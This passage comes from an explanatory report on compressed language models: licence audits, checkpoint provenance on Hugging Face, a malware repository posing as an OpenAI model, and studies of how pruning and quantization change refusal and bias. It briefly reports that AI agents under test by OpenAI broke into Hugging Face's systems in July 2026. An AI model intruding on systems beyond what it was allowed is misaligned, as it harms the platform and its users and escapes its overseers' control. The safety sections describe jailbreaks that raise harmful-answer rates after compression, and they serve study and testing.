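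The reading is doubtful for many projects. A program usually loads a model by name, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face, so the project itself may contain no weights. The project's MIT licence covers its own code. Meta requires people to pass on its agreement when they distribute Llama or a product that contains it. A project that contains only the model's name arguably distributes neither.

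### Missing licence texts

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 28,724 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. Every dataset, model and application in these chains was labelled with one of three permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. Each passed if its files contained a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text.

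| | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,015 datasets | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,077 models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 16,408 applications | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Leading organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations, only seven had both documents. Three came from Intel, three from the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of Meta's 133 or Google's 116 had both.

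The researchers searched for licences only in files with likely names, including README files. When they checked this method against full scans of 364 model repositories, it had missed every licence in just 2.2% of them, so it cannot explain the gap. They suggest that the platforms' designs contribute to the gap. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face publishers usually state the licence in the model card.

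Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text and notices, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving users without permission. This seems too pessimistic when developers release their own models. The conditions of the MIT and Apache licences apply to people who redistribute the work, so Google does not break them by publishing its own model without a licence file. The licence label is also good evidence that Google meant to give permission.

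Apache 2.0 requires a group that publishes a pruned version of Google's model to give recipients a copy of the licence. Leaving it out is probably a breach if copyright protects weights, whereas the same omission from Google's original release is only poor documentation. The published results do not separate original models from derivatives.

When the original has no licence file, a group can get the standard Apache text elsewhere. The MIT licence is harder to reconstruct because it includes the copyright holder's name, which the group may have to ask the developer to confirm.

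### Labels that change along the chain

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licence labels along 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They sorted the labels into seven categories, including permissive, AI-specific, share-alike (which requires derivatives to keep the same terms) and unknown.

The term "license laundering" covers two changes. Something built from material with no declared licence can acquire a definite label, or a licence category can disappear between the source material and what is built from it. For example, the popular text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

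At least one dataset, model or application had an unknown licence in 62.3% of the chains. Much of this was due to a few widely used datasets. For instance, the image collection ImageNet-1K had no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it declared one.

The other 87,639 chains had a known licence at every stage, and 37.5% of them lost at least one licence category. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category that imposes stronger obligations survived in less than 7% of cases, and share-alike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

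Both headline figures include cases that may be harmless. The researchers counted the label "other" as unknown, although Hugging Face publishers use it for custom licences such as NVIDIA's. They also counted any lost category as laundering, even if the new licence was stricter. For example, an application under the GPL, which requires derivatives to stay open source, can lawfully use an MIT model if it keeps the MIT notice. The researchers would still count this as laundering because the application's label no longer includes the permissive category.

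The researchers make recommendations for each group in the chain:

- Platforms should show the licences of the original material beside a model's own label and warn users about conflicts. Tool builders should generate machine-readable lists of components automatically.
- Publishers should name their training datasets in the model card's metadata and record each dataset's licence category. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name any.
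- Rights holders should not rely on a restrictive label alone, and should add contracts or gated access if they need people to comply.
- People who use a model should check the licences of its declared training data, and treat missing information as a risk.

A group that compresses a model can follow only part of the advice to publishers. It can copy the developer's list of training data and add the texts it used for calibration or distillation, but it usually cannot fill gaps in that list. Gating gives rights holders limited protection, since people can download NVIDIA's pruned Llama without first accepting Meta's conditions.

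### From a mismatch to a violation

The headline figures cannot be ranked or averaged, because they count different problems in different units.

| Problem | Rate | When it may be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Project's licence conflicts with the model's | 35.5% of links | The project does not distribute the model |
| Permissively labelled model lacks the text or notice | 96.8% of models | The publisher owns the model |
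| Licence unknown somewhere in the chain | 62.3% of chains | The owner gave permission in a custom licence or elsewhere |
| Licence category disappears | 37.5% of fully labelled chains | The new licence is stricter, or the old terms do not bind the next product |

A popular model appears in many links and chains, so one bad label can be counted hundreds of times. The check for licence texts counts each model only once.

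The problems also differ in seriousness. A publisher can add a missing licence file in minutes, but a conflicting label can lead a company to build a product on a model that its developer released only for non-commercial use. If the company sells the product, it may have broken a condition that the developer could enforce in court. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that open-source conditions can be enforceable through copyright, though that case concerned ordinary software, not weights.

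To show that a mismatch is a violation, an auditor would have to establish that the labels are accurate and that the owner has rights in the material. The auditor would also have to show that the user did something the licence regulates, such as distributing a copy, without separate permission and without meeting the conditions in another file. An automated comparison of labels cannot establish most of this. In the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues write that they are not lawyers and do not decide whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. In July, they describe their data as labels "as practitioners encounter" them, not as the underlying legal position.

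Another team's audit, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,180 GitHub projects that used 3,988 models and found licence conflicts in 52% of the supply chains. Its rule for conflicts was stricter, since it also counted missing licences and some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, which developers routinely use together. The team reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time the paper appeared. The confirmed cases show that at least some mismatches are real problems. The other 49 were not necessarily false alarms, since some developers may not have replied.

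A matching label does not prove compliance either. A pruned Llama model correctly labelled "llama3.1" would pass a label comparison even if its publisher had ignored Meta's other licence conditions.

### Compressed models

None of the three Queen's University audits reports separate results for quantized, merged, fine-tuned or pruned models. Their figures for applications are also a poor guide to compression. A compressed checkpoint contains the original developer's weights, or weights derived from them, so a group that publishes one can't argue that it merely referred to the model by name.

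Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared parent models with the models made from them, the step closest to compression. The licence label changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 labelled pairs. Gemma's terms most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, and changes in general tended to be from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. A change from Llama's terms to Apache 2.0 could mislead users badly, because it hides Meta's use policy and its threshold for large companies. The 14.98% also includes changes from MIT to Apache 2.0, which matter much less.

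Laufer and colleagues distinguish fine-tunes, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), quantized versions and merges. They have no category for pruning and do not say how often the licence changed in each group, so the 15% is only a rough guide to what happens when people compress models.

Pruned models do appear separately in a study by another team with members from Queen's University. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, searched the configuration files, tags and names of 317,133 language models for words that showed how people had made them. They could classify 150,044:

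| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 101,595 |
| Quantization | 29,510 |
| Merging | 13,641 |
| Adapters and similar methods | 2,276 |
| Distillation | 1,892 |
| Pruning | 601 |
| Deduplication | 529 |

The count of 601 pruned models is probably too low. The search matched words such as "pruned" and "sparse", which do not appear in names like Minitron or REAP, and each model could be assigned only one method. The data also date from January 2025, before Cerebras released its REAP models.

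Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible licences in 87 of 250 different sequences of labels, or 34.8%. They counted each sequence once, whether one model or thousands followed it, so 34.8% is not the share of models with a conflict. They also did not break down the conflicts by method, so these studies do not show whether groups that prune models handle licences better or worse than others.

The February audit covered 15 organisations, including two that specialise in compressed or converted models: Unsloth AI, which publishes many quantized models, and MLX Community, the volunteers who pruned Kimi K3. None of the 20 datasets and models sampled from these two had a licence text or a copyright notice. This is weak evidence about such publishers, because the sample is tiny and the published table does not show how many of the 20 were compressed.

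### "Licence inherited from the base model"

A model card might list the licence only as "licence inherited from the base model". Readers can see from this that the releasing group claims no new terms, but they have to find the original page to learn the terms. If the metadata has no licence tag, an automated audit would record the licence as unknown.

Tagging a pruned Apache model "apache-2.0" would solve that problem, and its label would match its parent's. The model would still fail the February test without the licence text and a copyright notice. The sentence alone does not meet Apache 2.0's conditions for redistribution either, and for a pruned Llama it would fall even further short of Meta's conditions.

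NVIDIA's *Minitron-4B-Base* has a licence file, but the file is empty, so the model would fail a test that looks for the licence text. NVIDIA's pruned Llama has a notice file but no licence file, so it would have passed only half of the February test if the test had covered Llama licences.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on compressing language models by fusing their layers, handles licences more carefully. It names the licences of the models it used, including Apache 2.0, the Llama terms and Gemma's terms, and the README in its code repository reproduces them in full. A group that also publishes compressed weights would need to put the relevant licence text and notices in the same repository as the weights, since people who download a checkpoint may never see the code.

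## Identifying and trusting a checkpoint on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and anyone with an account can upload one. Someone who finds a pruned model there has to work out which model it was pruned from and whether the files are safe to open. The platform records some information automatically, but the publisher writes most of what appears on a model's page.

### How the platform records a model's origin

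Every model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder of files with an address in the form owner/name. Hugging Face manages these folders with Git, a program that saves each set of changes as a "commit". Each commit has a hash, a string of letters and digits that identifies one exact version of the folder. For a large weight file, Git keeps a short pointer that contains the file's checksum. Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, but these keep no history, so they are poorly suited to checkpoints that other people need to cite.

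The owner of a checkpoint can replace its files without changing its address, so the address alone does not identify a version. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* includes an example from April 2024, when somebody renamed some of the internal labels in a 440 MB weight file. The new file had the same name and size as the old one, and only the checksum differed. Changing the weights themselves would also have left the name and size the same.

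Publishers use the "base_model" field of the model card to state which model theirs came from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations a model can have to its base: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. The platform infers the relation unless the publisher sets it.

Hugging Face has no separate derivative type for pruned models, so the half-zeroed Llama of June 2026 is one of about 2,800 models under "Finetuned". In May 2026 the platform added a button that hides every derivative model and a filter that shows only one type of derivative, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*. Users can filter for all the quantized models, but to find pruned ones they have to search names and tags for words such as "pruned" or "REAP", which works only if publishers used those words.

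The field also gives the base model's name without its version, so if its developer later replaces the weights, the same entry will point to different files.

### Access, storage and deletion

The owner of a gated model can approve access requests automatically or one at a time, and can ask for details such as the user's country or purpose. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that owners can withdraw access at any time, though this only stops further downloads. New repositories are open by default, so a group that prunes a gated model has to set up its own gate if it wants one.

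An extra setting for gated models blocks users in the European Union. A developer could use it to support a licence like Llama 4's, which excludes companies based there. The platform determines a user's location from their IP address, so someone who connects through a server in another country could probably get past the block.

Hugging Face sets no fixed limit on public storage for free accounts, but it limits private storage to 100 GB. Cerebras's pruned MiniMax-M2 needs about 152 GB, so a group with a free account could not upload a model that large privately to test the download before publishing it. A single file can't exceed 500 GB, and Hugging Face recommends keeping each file below 200 GB. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, needs at least four files to stay within the limit and at least eight to follow the recommendation. Each file has its own checksum.

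Owners can delete files or whole repositories, or "squash" a repository's history into a single commit, which Hugging Face suggests as a way to free up space. Neither action can be undone. A commit hash that someone else recorded may then refer to a version that nobody can download, so a group that wants others to be able to rebuild its model should keep its own copy of the base model.

A digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent reference that journals use for articles, gives more protection. Hugging Face has offered DOIs for models since 2022 (*Introducing DOI*, 2022), and each one refers to a particular version. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that once a repository has a DOI, its owner must ask the support staff before deleting, renaming or hiding it. Squashing is not on the list of locked actions. The owner's full name also goes to DataCite, which registers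 the identifiers, so an anonymous account set up for reviewers cannot use a DOI.

Permanence can also be a problem if the owner of some of the source material withdraws permission. A publisher asked about this in the forum thread *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, and the only suggestion was to email Hugging Face. A pruned model carries a similar risk because it contains someone else's weights.

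### Three rebuilt models

Three model cards show how much people record when they apply a published pruning method. The card for LiamCarter's *Qwen3-8B* describes a model pruned with GRASPrune, which deletes channels and groups of attention heads. The card for elastix-ai's *HyperPrune-Llama-2-7B-4to8* describes a run of HyperPrune, which trains a small network to choose which weights to zero. The third card is for *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Wanda unstructured_50*, a Llama model with half its weights set to zero.

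| | GRASPrune, Qwen3-8B | HyperPrune, Llama 2 7B | Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the base model | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Version of the pruning code | Full commit hash | Short commit hash | Not given |
| Changes to the code | None mentioned | Patches, with details in a separate report | None mentioned |
| Calibration data | Not given | 128 samples from SlimPajama | 128 samples from C4 |
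| Random seed | Not given | 42 | 0 |
| Amount removed | Target of 20%, with a report for each layer | 50.05%, measured | 50%, with a count for each matrix |
| Software and chip | Not given | Given | Given |
| Checksum file | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Wanda model is the easiest to check, even without the code version. Wanda never changes the weights it keeps, so anyone can compare the file with Meta's original, weight by weight. Each weight should be either zero or identical to the original, and half the weights in each pruned matrix should be zero. If so, nobody has trained the model further or inserted new weights. The comparison can't show that Wanda chose which weights to set to zero, but repeating the run takes less than three minutes and would mostly settle that.

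The tests on the Wanda card are much weaker evidence. The uploader measured perplexity on 12,837 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the card marks three trial prompts as "pass" without showing the answers. The published log also includes folder paths that contain a user name, which is a risk in an anonymous submission.

The HyperPrune card is the most informative of the three. Elastix-ai explains that it changed the calibration text and pruned all 32 layers, whereas the method's own settings leave two layers unpruned. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.64, compared with 8.77 in the HyperPrune paper and 5.47 for the unpruned model.

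Elastix-ai also found that, under the default settings, HyperPrune's network chooses which weights to zero only in the first 200 rows of each matrix, or about 3.5% of the weights. SparseGPT, an older method, chooses the rest. The resulting model therefore provides little evidence of how well HyperPrune's network chooses weights, and no benchmark score would have revealed this. Anyone can confirm the percentage from the shapes of Llama 2's matrices.

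The card also describes a different sparsity pattern from the one in the repository's name. The "4to8" in the name suggests that four weights in every eight are zero, but the card describes the stricter 2:4 pattern, with two zeros in every four. Two tables on the card give different figures for perplexity per word on the same Wikipedia test, 21.65 and 15.41. Somebody may have reused text from the card of a related model.

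A short script could check almost instantly which pattern the file uses. There are 70 ways to zero four weights out of eight, and 36 of them put two zeros in each half. If the model used the looser pattern, which only requires four zeros in every eight weights, and the zeros fell at random, about half of its groups of eight would look like 2:4. The chance of twenty groups in a row doing so would be about one in 600,000.

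Checking the remaining weights is harder, because HyperPrune adjusts them to make up for the deleted ones. A user can't compare them directly with Meta's and would have to repeat the run, which took elastix-ai 22 minutes on one chip.

LiamCarter identifies the exact GRASPrune code and provides a checksum but leaves out the calibration texts and the seed. The code's default settings might supply these details, if LiamCarter used them. The GRASPrune paper found that average accuracy changed little with the choice of text, so a rebuilt model would probably score about the same without matching the file. LiamCarter notes that the 20% target applies to the parts GRASPrune can remove, not to the file size. LiamCarter also warns that nobody has validated the model for safety, and neither of the other two cards lists a safety test.

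### The minimum record for rebuilding a model

None of the three cards is complete. To rebuild a pruned file exactly, a stranger would need:

- the base model's address and commit hash;
- the pruning code's address and commit hash, with any patches;
- every setting, including the random seed and any layers left whole;
- the calibration texts, or the dataset's version and the rule for choosing passages from it;
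- the main software versions, the type of chip and the number format;
- a checksum for each finished weight file.

The base model's commit hash is the easiest item to add, but all three cards lack it. The seed is useful only with the other items, because the same seed can select different passages if the dataset or code has changed.

If a compression method deletes parts of a model without changing the remaining weights, a list of the deleted parts can replace every item except the base model's version and the checksums. The other items still matter to anyone who wants to know why those parts were removed.

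A checksum shows only whether two files are identical, so it will fail even if the rebuilt model differs from the original in just a few borderline weights. The share of weights that are zero and a few test scores, which the Wanda uploader and elastix-ai both published, help users tell a near copy from a different model.

### Files that can run code

Some weight files can run a program when opened. Older model files ending in ".bin" or ".pth" often use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which can contain instructions as well as data. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to use safetensors because it is safer and faster.

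A pruned model in a safe format may still require the user to run someone else's code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains code for each common model design, and the configuration file supplies details such as layer width. The half-zeroed Llama loads normally because its matrices kept their shape. Deleting the same number of experts from every layer usually changes only one number in the configuration.

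GRASPrune removes different amounts from different layers, but the standard program for Qwen3 requires every layer to have the same shape. LiamCarter therefore tells users to download the GRASPrune code and run its special loader. The instructions also turn on "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets Transformers run Python files from a model's repository. Transformers already supports the original Qwen3, so the setting may be unnecessary here.

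Nothing suggests that this code is harmful. But once users run a publisher's program, the safe weight format no longer protects them, because the program can do anything their account can do. They can reduce the risk by reading the code, pinning it to a specific commit so that it can't change, and running it on a machine that holds no passwords or private files.

### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026 criminals used a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter to imitate OpenAI's real openai/privacy-filter. They copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a loading script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer described the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

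Safetensors would not have helped, because the harmful code was in the script rather than the weights. The criminals had given that code a name that suggested it was verifying a checksum.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's Trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Hugging Face removed it after a report from HiddenLayer, which found that 657 of the accounts that had liked it had names following one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. According to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the attackers probably made some of the downloads too, so the number of victims is unknown and could be far below 244,000.

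Downloads and likes are poor evidence of trust because a program can produce both. According to Hugging Face's release checklist, visits and likes also move a model up the Trending list, which brings it more visitors. At best, a high count shows that many people found a model, and few of them will have inspected its code. The half-zeroed Llama, which users can check against Meta's original, had 22 downloads in the month before somebody saved its page, while the fake model had about 11,000 times as many.

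HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with a nearly identical script. Five had names containing "GGUF", a file format used mostly for quantized models. Compressed models make good bait because users often download them from people they have never heard of. Users could have checked the fake OpenAI model by seeing whether OpenAI's website linked to the repository. That check is less useful for compressed models, since the original developer often has no connection with the people who compress its work.

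### The July 2026 intrusion

An attacker who breaks into Hugging Face could in principle alter a file without changing the publisher's name. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the platform's systems in July 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the platform's timeline, reported that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It had checked its own software packages and found them clean. It was more cautious about user-uploaded models, datasets and applications, saying only that it had "found no evidence of tampering".

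Those findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders might have been able to change a package even if no unauthorised one was released. The same caution applies to model files.

The assurance about hosted files rests on Hugging Face's own checks, because the outside investigation of the incident examined how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They conducted it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

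Users who had recorded a model's checksums before 9 July could check its files themselves. A checksum copied from the website afterwards is weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace a file might also be able to replace the checksum beside it. This is a good reason to print checksums in a paper or keep them on a separate site.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs use an account. Someone with a stolen token could upload files under the publisher's name if the token had write permission. A month earlier, the platform had introduced a way for automated build systems to publish models without storing a token that could be stolen.

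### Signatures and component lists

A digital signature can protect files even if somebody breaks into the platform. The publisher's software calculates a checksum for every file and signs the list with a secret key. Users check the signature with a matching public key, or with a certificate that links it to a particular account. If someone without the secret key changes a file, the check fails.

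The signature proves that the holder of the key approved those exact files, but not that the model card is accurate or that the publisher is honest. The people behind the fake OpenAI model could have made a valid signature with their own key, so users have to know whose signature to expect.

Compression makes a checkpoint's origin harder to verify, because any change to a weight file invalidates the original signature. If MiniMax signed its model, the signature would no longer match after Cerebras pruned it. Cerebras could sign the pruned files, and Cao could sign the quantized ones. To connect the three versions, each would also have to sign a statement listing the checksums of the files it started with and the files it produced. Users would still have to trust those statements unless they could repeat the compression.

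The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025, and NVIDIA has used it for models in its own catalogue. But signing is not yet a usual part of publishing a model. Hugging Face's release checklist has no step for it, and none of the three cards mentions a signature. LiamCarter's checksum file can reveal a damaged download, but anyone able to replace the weights in that repository could also replace the checksum file.

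A component list, often called a bill of materials, is a machine-readable record of what went into a model. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. A list for the pruned MiniMax-M2 could identify the original model, the pruning software, the calibration datasets and the licence of each. A company that later learned of a problem with one of those datasets could search its lists for every affected model.

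Such a list is only the publisher's account. Readers can check some entries, such as checksums, against the files, but they usually can't detect a training dataset that the publisher left out. A signature would show who wrote the list but wouldn't make it more accurate.

Both standards can describe an entire chain of datasets, models and applications, but Jewitt and colleagues found in their July 2026 audit that no tool fills in the lists automatically. A tool that drew on Hugging Face's existing metadata would copy its mistakes, including wrong licence labels, and would find no recognisable licence tag for 65% of models. LiamCarter includes a machine-readable file about the origin of the pruned Qwen model, but the card does not identify it as either standard, so ordinary software might not be able to read it.

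A file can pass every one of these checks and still misbehave once a user compresses it.

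## What tests found about safety after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for a phishing email. A compressed model may refuse less often than the original, more often, or on different requests. The scores that groups usually publish when they release compressed models do not show these changes. Lasby and colleagues, for example, measured only the capabilities of REAP's pruned models. Other researchers have measured refusals, bias and toxic language before and after compression, mostly on models with fewer than 60 billion parameters.

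### How the tests work

In a refusal test, testers give the same list of harmful requests to the original model and the compressed one, and a judge labels every answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Many researchers instead report the share that get a harmful answer. The two figures may not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful.

Testers often present each request twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, which is text added to stop the model from refusing. They also need the original model's results, because models differ widely before compression. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeStart* that the unmodified Moonlight-16B gave harmful answers to 37.3% of plain requests, while Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did so for 1.3%. A rate of 20% after compression would therefore be an improvement for Moonlight-16B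 but a serious decline for Qwen3-30B.

The simplest way to judge an answer is to check it for words from a list. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". An answer that gave full instructions and then warned that they were dangerous would count as a refusal.

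Other testers use a language model as the judge, which is better but still makes mistakes. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and had two people label 587 answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. For one model, harmful answers rose by 18.4 percentage points based on the classifier's labels, and by 13.6 points based on the human labels when only clearly harmful answers were counted. The classifier's figure was higher because it also included most partially harmful answers. Von Rad and colleagues compared their two automated judges with human labels on 200 examples and found agreement of 97% and 91%.

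A model damaged by compression may also write nonsense that judges could mistake for a refusal. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested a model that handles images and text, therefore scored every answer separately for safety and coherence.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so a good test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

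Toxicity tests use a classifier to rate how offensive a model's text is. Bias tests compare how a model treats different groups of people. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* used pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic term, using about 600 such terms in total, and measured whether one sentence was more predictable to the model than the other. The effects of pruning, quantization and distillation differed strongly between Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

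### Why other scores can stay steady

Whether a model refuses a request often depends on the first word or two of its answer. For example, a model might give a 55% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 45% to one that leads to a harmful answer. Testers usually make the model pick the most likely option at each step, so it would refuse. If compression changed the probabilities to 48% and 52%, the model would give the harmful answer instead.

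Perplexity would hardly change. The model's prediction error on that one token would rise from −ln 0.55 = 0.60 to −ln 0.48 = 0.73. If the other 199 tokens in a reference text stayed equally predictable, perplexity would rise by less than 0.1%. Testers would usually miss even that increase, because they measure perplexity on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Coding tests contain no harmful requests either.

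Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They made mixture-of-experts models run a quarter to a third fewer experts for each token, which speeds up serving without deleting anything or creating a new checkpoint. On Qwen1.5-MoE, an older Alibaba model, 101 answers to jailbreak prompts changed from safe to harmful, and 92 of those differed from the original at the first token. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by at most 1.8 points across the eight models with accuracy results.

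The researchers traced much of the change to a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal numbers that earlier work had linked to refusals. Running fewer experts moved the model's state at the end of the prompt along this direction, towards the values typical of harmless requests. Moving it back removed 97% of the rise in harmful answers due to the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% on Ai2's OLMoE.

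Calibration data could cause similar damage when a group permanently deletes experts. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety behaviour in a mixture-of-experts model tends to concentrate in a few experts. If the calibration texts contain no harmful requests, REAP could give a low score to an expert that matters mainly for refusals, as it did to the experts that handle Japanese in OpenMOSE's GLM-5.3-Flash.

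### Mixture-of-experts models

*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on releases like REAP. It covers Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B, which also appear in the REAP paper, and two of its authors helped develop REAP. The researchers compressed the models by reducing the number of experts, quantizing the weights or setting individual weights to zero. They also varied the share of safety data.

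The results of pruning and merging experts depended heavily on the safety data. HC-SMoE, the merging method that REAP outperformed on code, was the least stable overall. Quantization was generally steadier but still changed the models' behaviour. Zeroing individual weights sometimes caused large shifts.

Szentmiklossy and colleagues compared models' answers to identical prompts and found that some heavily pruned models had moved further from the original, even though they looked less erratic on certain fairness benchmarks. A better benchmark score therefore did not mean that pruning had preserved the model's behaviour.

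These findings matter for Cerebras's coding models because the calibration data Cerebras described covers only code and tool use. Adding safety examples might have preserved a different set of experts. Without a refusal test on both versions, nobody can tell whether the difference would be large.

In *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, Hyeon and Do (2026) compressed Qwen3-30B with REAP and HC-SMoE, and Google's Gemma 4 26B with two other methods. They report that scores fell from 0.812 to 0.708 on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, and from 0.421 to 0.365 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Neither test measures refusals, and Hyeon and Do treat the scores as diagnostics, not as proof of safety or danger.

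Their work also helps explain how behaviour can change when the remaining experts keep their original weights. They checked which experts the router picked for each token in each layer. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts removed or merged away, the router picked exactly the same set as before in only 8% of cases, and with a quarter gone, it did so in 32%. Nearly all the other cases mixed old and new choices, so most tokens passed through a somewhat different model.

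With a short round of further training on 3,000 web texts, Hyeon and Do recovered an average of 37% of the performance lost on 28 benchmarks. They warn that this is not a safety measure, and that training on safety data might give different results. A group that repairs its model this way has to test refusals afterwards, because the training changes the weights again.

The most detailed refusal figures for mixture-of-experts models come from the experiments with fewer experts per token. The table shows the share of 472 requests that received an answer that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful. The jailbreak told the model not to refuse.

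| Model | Plain requests, original (%) | Change (points) | Jailbreak, original (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6 | 0.0 | 46.6 | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 3.4 | −0.6 | 24.2 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3 | +3.4 | 43.6 | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7 | +0.8 | 41.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | −0.6 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 37.3 | −4.9 | 86.9 | −5.3 |

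The largest change in the table was in Qwen1.5-MoE, which gave harmful answers to many more of the jailbreak prompts after compression. It gave harmful answers to plain requests just as often as before, so testing only those would have missed the change. The share of harmless requests it refused fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, so a test of over-refusal would have suggested an improvement.

The results also depend on the judge. On Ling-lite, the share of harmful answers under the jailbreak rose by 0.8 points according to Llama Guard 3 but fell by 4.7 points when a second classifier judged the same answers. In the human labels for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of clearly harmful answers rose by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

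These numbers do not transfer directly to a REAP checkpoint. Refusals weakened mainly in models that do not rescale the router's weights when fewer experts run, which shrinks the experts' total contribution. All five of these models gave significantly more harmful answers at some setting. Of the four models that do rescale, only Qwen3-30B gave significantly more harmful answers, and only when it ran two of its usual eight experts and its accuracy had collapsed. A REAP model would largely avoid this cause because it still runs the full number of experts for each token. It has a different problem, because some of the experts the router would have chosen have been removed.

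### Pruning individual weights

Li and colleagues tested six dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They set the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights to zero, a method called magnitude pruning that needs no calibration data. They also quantized each model to eight bits and to four bits. They gave each version the same 100 harmful requests, without a jailbreak.

They report how many answers switched between refusal and compliance, and how many refusals the model lost. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the refusals gained, assuming both are shares of all 100 requests. Each cell in the table shows refusals lost, then refusals gained.

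| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |

A lost refusal could give a user instructions that the original model withheld. But the total number of refusals mostly stayed the same or rose. It fell in only three of the twelve pruned versions, all with 20% of their weights removed. Gemma 2 2B lost at most two refusals under pruning and gained more than it lost.

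McNemar's test checks whether the numbers of refusals lost and gained are too unequal to be due to chance. Of the 24 comparisons, only those for the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B were significant at the usual 5% level, and both versions had gained refusals. Even those gains are doubtful because the judge identified refusals from a word list, so a compressed model that added the word "illegal" to a harmful answer would have appeared to gain a refusal.

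Von Rad and colleagues removed far more, setting half the weights to zero. Their safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses harmful requests and avoids needless refusals. Their fairness score covers stereotypes, insulting assumptions about groups and biased preferences. The table gives each version's score as a percentage of the original model's, so a figure above 100 is an improvement.

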